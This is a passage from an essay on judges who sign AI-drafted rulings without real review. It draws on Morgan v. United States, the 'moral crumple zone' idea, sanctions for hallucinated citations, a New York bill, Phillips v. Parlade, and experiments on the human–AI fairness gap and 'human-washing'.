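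Even when a judge does very little, the clerk who drafted the opinion had his own reasons for what he wrote. If his draft in a landlord-tenant case ignores a letter from the tenant, the judge can ask him why, and he can tell her whether he read the letter and what he made of it. A model will also answer, but its answer is new text that may not describe how it produced the draft. A clerk may also find that he can't write a convincing opinion for the landlord and tell the judge so, whereas a model could probably write a fluent opinion for either side.

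If a judge signs a model's draft in a tenant's case without reading it, nobody may have thought the case through, whereas a clerk who wrote the draft would normally have done so.

A judge can also train a clerk over a year or two and learn which mistakes he makes. She can give a model instructions, but its supplier may replace it with a version that makes unfamiliar mistakes. She can dismiss a clerk or stop using a model, but only the clerk has a career to protect, which gives him a reason to be careful.

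A defender of AI drafts can reply that many clerks are just out of law school, and that litigants can't question them and rarely know which clerk wrote what. A court can test a model on hundreds of closed cases, which nobody does with a clerk. If the model makes fewer mistakes, litigants may be better off with its drafts. That is a good reason to use the model, but it doesn't show that a judge who signs its draft has decided the case.

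The comparison also assumes that the clerk did the work himself. An intern had used ChatGPT for one of the two withdrawn federal rulings, and a clerk had used Perplexity for the other. A judge who trusts a draft because she trusts her clerk may be relying on reasoning that the clerk did not do.

### The one who decides must hear

In the 1930s, the US Supreme Court considered whether an official can decide a case that his staff have prepared. The Secretary of Agriculture had capped what agents could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. A statute entitled the agents to a full hearing first. They alleged that the Secretary had relied on what his employees told him, without hearing or reading any of the evidence or arguments.

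In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the Secretary of Agriculture had not given the hearing the statute required if, as alleged, he decided without considering the evidence. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, who compared this duty to a judge's. An examiner could take the evidence, and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the Secretary had to consider and appraise it himself.

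*Morgan* concerned a government department, but it would be odd to expect less of a court. By analogy, a judge could let a model sort the tenant's file and summarise the arguments, as long as she then considered the evidence. A judge who read only the draft ruling would not have heard the case in Hughes's sense.

The dispute returned to the Supreme Court, and later decisions made the duty very hard to enforce. The Secretary had testified that he dipped into the bulky record from time to time to get its drift, read the briefs and talked to his staff. In 1938 the court declined to probe his mental processes, although it set the order aside because the agents had no fair chance to answer the government's claims. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941) it added that he should never have had to testify about how he reached his decision, since nobody could question a judge that way. Under *Citizens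 to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), if an official has made formal findings, a court needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before it can ask him how he reached his decision.

This limit makes sense because losing parties would otherwise routinely call judges as witnesses, and people often misremember their own reasoning. But it also protects a judge who considered nothing, because the tenant has almost no way to find out.

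A drafting tool could record when the judge opened the draft, which pages of the file she viewed and what she changed. These records might provide evidence of her review without requiring anyone to testify. Similar records have exposed approvals given without real review in other fields. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Courts would probably treat a judge's logs as part of her confidential deliberations, though a body that disciplines judges could perhaps inspect them in private. The logs could also mislead, since she may have read the file on paper.

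### Whether judges are a moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who work with automated systems to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When such a system fails, the nearest human may take the blame for something they had little power to control, and this protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room indicated that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. Much of the blame fell on the operators.

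Most judges have more control than those operators and take less of the blame. A judge can usually choose whether to use a chatbot and can ignore its output, and litigants normally can't sue her. The idea fits better where a court imposes the tool. In China, for example, a judge may feel pressure to follow software that flags unusual rulings, and may then have to answer for its mistakes.

Blame can also move away from the judge. If Albright is right, a tool's lenient recommendations protect bail judges from blame. When a court order contains invented law, the people who prepared it may face worse consequences than the judge who signed it. In Hannah Payne's case, the Georgia Supreme Court suspended the prosecutor who had drafted the order, and admonished her boss, the district attorney, over the dissent of two justices. It told Jewel Scott, the judge who had signed the order, to redo it without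 help from the lawyers on either side, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026). Scott had the power to decide but faced the mildest consequences. The prosecutor was not a moral crumple zone, though, because she chose to use AI and could have checked the citations.

### What happens to people who sign

American courts treat a lawyer's signature as a promise that she has checked the document. In a Kansas patent case, a lawyer under personal strain used ChatGPT to find cases for two filings and never verified the cases. His partners did not read the filing, an associate made a few changes, and the local lawyer looked at it briefly. All five signed, and Judge Julie Robinson held that they had all violated Rule 11 because none had checked that the cases existed and supported the arguments. The sanctions totaled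 $12,000, including $5,000 for the lawyer who used ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations*.

In the Mississippi case in which both sides filed invented citations, the two local lawyers who had signed without reading were each fined $1,000 and disqualified (Lat, 2026, *Judicial Notice (06.14.26)*). Judge Sharion Aycock called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp", according to Blaze News.

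Judges have no equivalent of Rule 11. An appeal may correct a bad ruling, but the judge who made it usually suffers only some embarrassment. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, points out in ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* that lawyers who make mistakes get sanctioned, but when judges make them, "it becomes the law".

An appeals court occasionally goes further and removes the judge from the case. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit took the lawsuit over Mississippi's diversity law away from Henry Wingate and vacated a later injunction he had issued in it, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). Wingate had maintained that the invented material did not affect his reasoning. The appeals judges objected that he had cut it out without explaining why his order should stand without it. They expected him to struggle to set aside his earlier views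 and thought returning the case to him would lower public respect for the courts, as quoted in National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026). They also found serious legal errors, so the decision doesn't establish that a judge will be removed from a case merely for signing unchecked AI text.

Yvonne Campos, a judge in San Diego, told the Stanford conference that the California appeal court's decision in the dog dispute put judges on notice. As Saxena reports her view, a judge who signs AI-generated work without checking it can now be disciplined.

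A bill introduced in New York in November 2026 would make a judge's responsibility more explicit. Issuing an order that contained "fabricated legal authority" would be misconduct, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). The state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would decide how culpable the judge was, whether the fabrication affected the outcome, and whether to sanction her. The bill's sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, hopes to pass it in 2027.

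The bill would punish bad citations rather than the failure to decide. A judge who signed a draft unread would be safe if every authority in it was real, while one who worked through the whole case but missed an invented citation could face an investigation, although the commission could take her care into account. The choice is understandable, because a commission can prove that a cited case doesn't exist much more easily than it can prove that a judge didn't think through her decision.

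### What *Phillips v. Parlade* left undecided

In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada considered an allegation that a judge had let AI make an entire decision. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, had filed five motions in a family case before a state judge, Mari Parlade. She denied all five in one document because they lacked a required heading. Phillips said his motions did include the heading, but not in capital letters. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Phillips took this as proof that Parlade had relied on AI without checking the result. This is weak evidence, because a hurried person could have made the same mistake.

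Judges in the United States are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they act in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a ruling made "without any discretionary human thought" was not a judicial act. Judge Gloria Navarro disagreed and dismissed the lawsuit. She reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that this ruling concerned a case pending before Parlade (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*).

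Her test depends on the kind of act, and hardly at all on how the judge carried it out. The Supreme Court had applied immunity just as broadly in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978). An Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and did not notify the girl, but when she later sued, the court held that he was immune.

Navarro ruled only that Phillips could not bring this lawsuit against Parlade, even if Parlade had used AI as alleged. Navarro did not decide whether she had, and Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the claim. Navarro also did not hold that a judge may legally or ethically let AI make her decisions. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* cites Eugene Volokh's point that litigants in Phillips's position can still appeal, seek other remedies in the state courts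 or file a disciplinary complaint.

Judges have immunity so that they can rule without fear that the loser will sue them. Phillips illustrates why they might need it. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), this was at least his tenth federal case alleging misconduct connected with state court proceedings, and he had won none of them. The ruling is therefore not a theory of what makes a decision a judge's own.

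A gap remains, though, if a judge delegates everything to a model and the ruling it produces is legally correct. The losing party couldn't sue the judge, and an appeal court that reviewed only the result would probably uphold the ruling. Volokh, who cares about the quality of the opinion, might see little harm in this. Someone who thinks the state owes each litigant a human decision would say the losing party had suffered the wrong that a human judge is supposed to prevent.

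### What people think is fair

Courts worry about the appearance of delegation as well as delegation itself. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit commented on a Texas judge who had told the Wall Street Journal how he used AI on parts of an election-law case. The appeal judges were not sure that it was the case before them, but they warned against letting the public think that federal judges outsource their judgment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

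People tend to regard a court run by a machine as less fair than one run by a human. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found this gap in two experiments, although it narrowed when litigants had a hearing in the machine's court. A larger project, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a human reviewer would close the gap. In two experiments, a total of 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Depending on the version, the decision-maker was a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say.

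The human reviewer eliminated the gap, even when the review was brief. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, an earlier account of the project, explains that the researchers compared thorough and brief reviews by the judge.

Supporters of assisted judging can take this as good news. People seem to care that a human has authority over the result, and the assisted judge does, since she can reject the recommendation. The losing party also knows whose decision to appeal. Earlier research suggests that people are more willing to obey the law when they consider its procedures fair, so this trust has practical value. On this reading, participants considered the quality of the review but thought the presence of an accountable human mattered more.

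Chen and colleagues raise the possibility of what they call "human-washing". If people trust a brief review as much as a thorough one, a court can make a flawed algorithm look legitimate by adding a person who barely looks at its output. Suppose a thorough review takes 30 minutes per file and catches eight of the tool's ten errors in 1,000 files, while a brief one takes three minutes and catches one. Switching to brief reviews would save the court 450 hours without reducing public trust, but seven more people would get a wrong decision.

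The experiments support this worry more than the reassurance. If people trust a procedure equally whether or not a judge examines the case, their trust can't be evidence that she examined it. But the participants rated descriptions of procedures, not their own cases, and a tenant who lost her home after a three-minute review might well feel differently.

The human reviewer completely closed the gap between robot and human courts among white and conservative participants, but only partly closed it among Black liberals. This doesn't necessarily mean that Black liberals distrust algorithms more, because in the earlier account the gap was already smaller among Black participants. Some may have less confidence in human judges, so adding one reassures them less, but the published summaries don't establish this.

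A further experiment could help separate the two readings by telling participants how often the judge changes the algorithm's recommendations and how many of its errors she catches. If their ratings fell when they learned that she never changed anything, they had presumably assumed that her review was real, and a court where the judge only signed the recommendations would be exploiting that assumption. If the ratings stayed the same, people would seem to value a human's formal authority for its own sake. A court could then learn from their approval what the public accepts, but not whether the reviewer protects anyone from mistakes.
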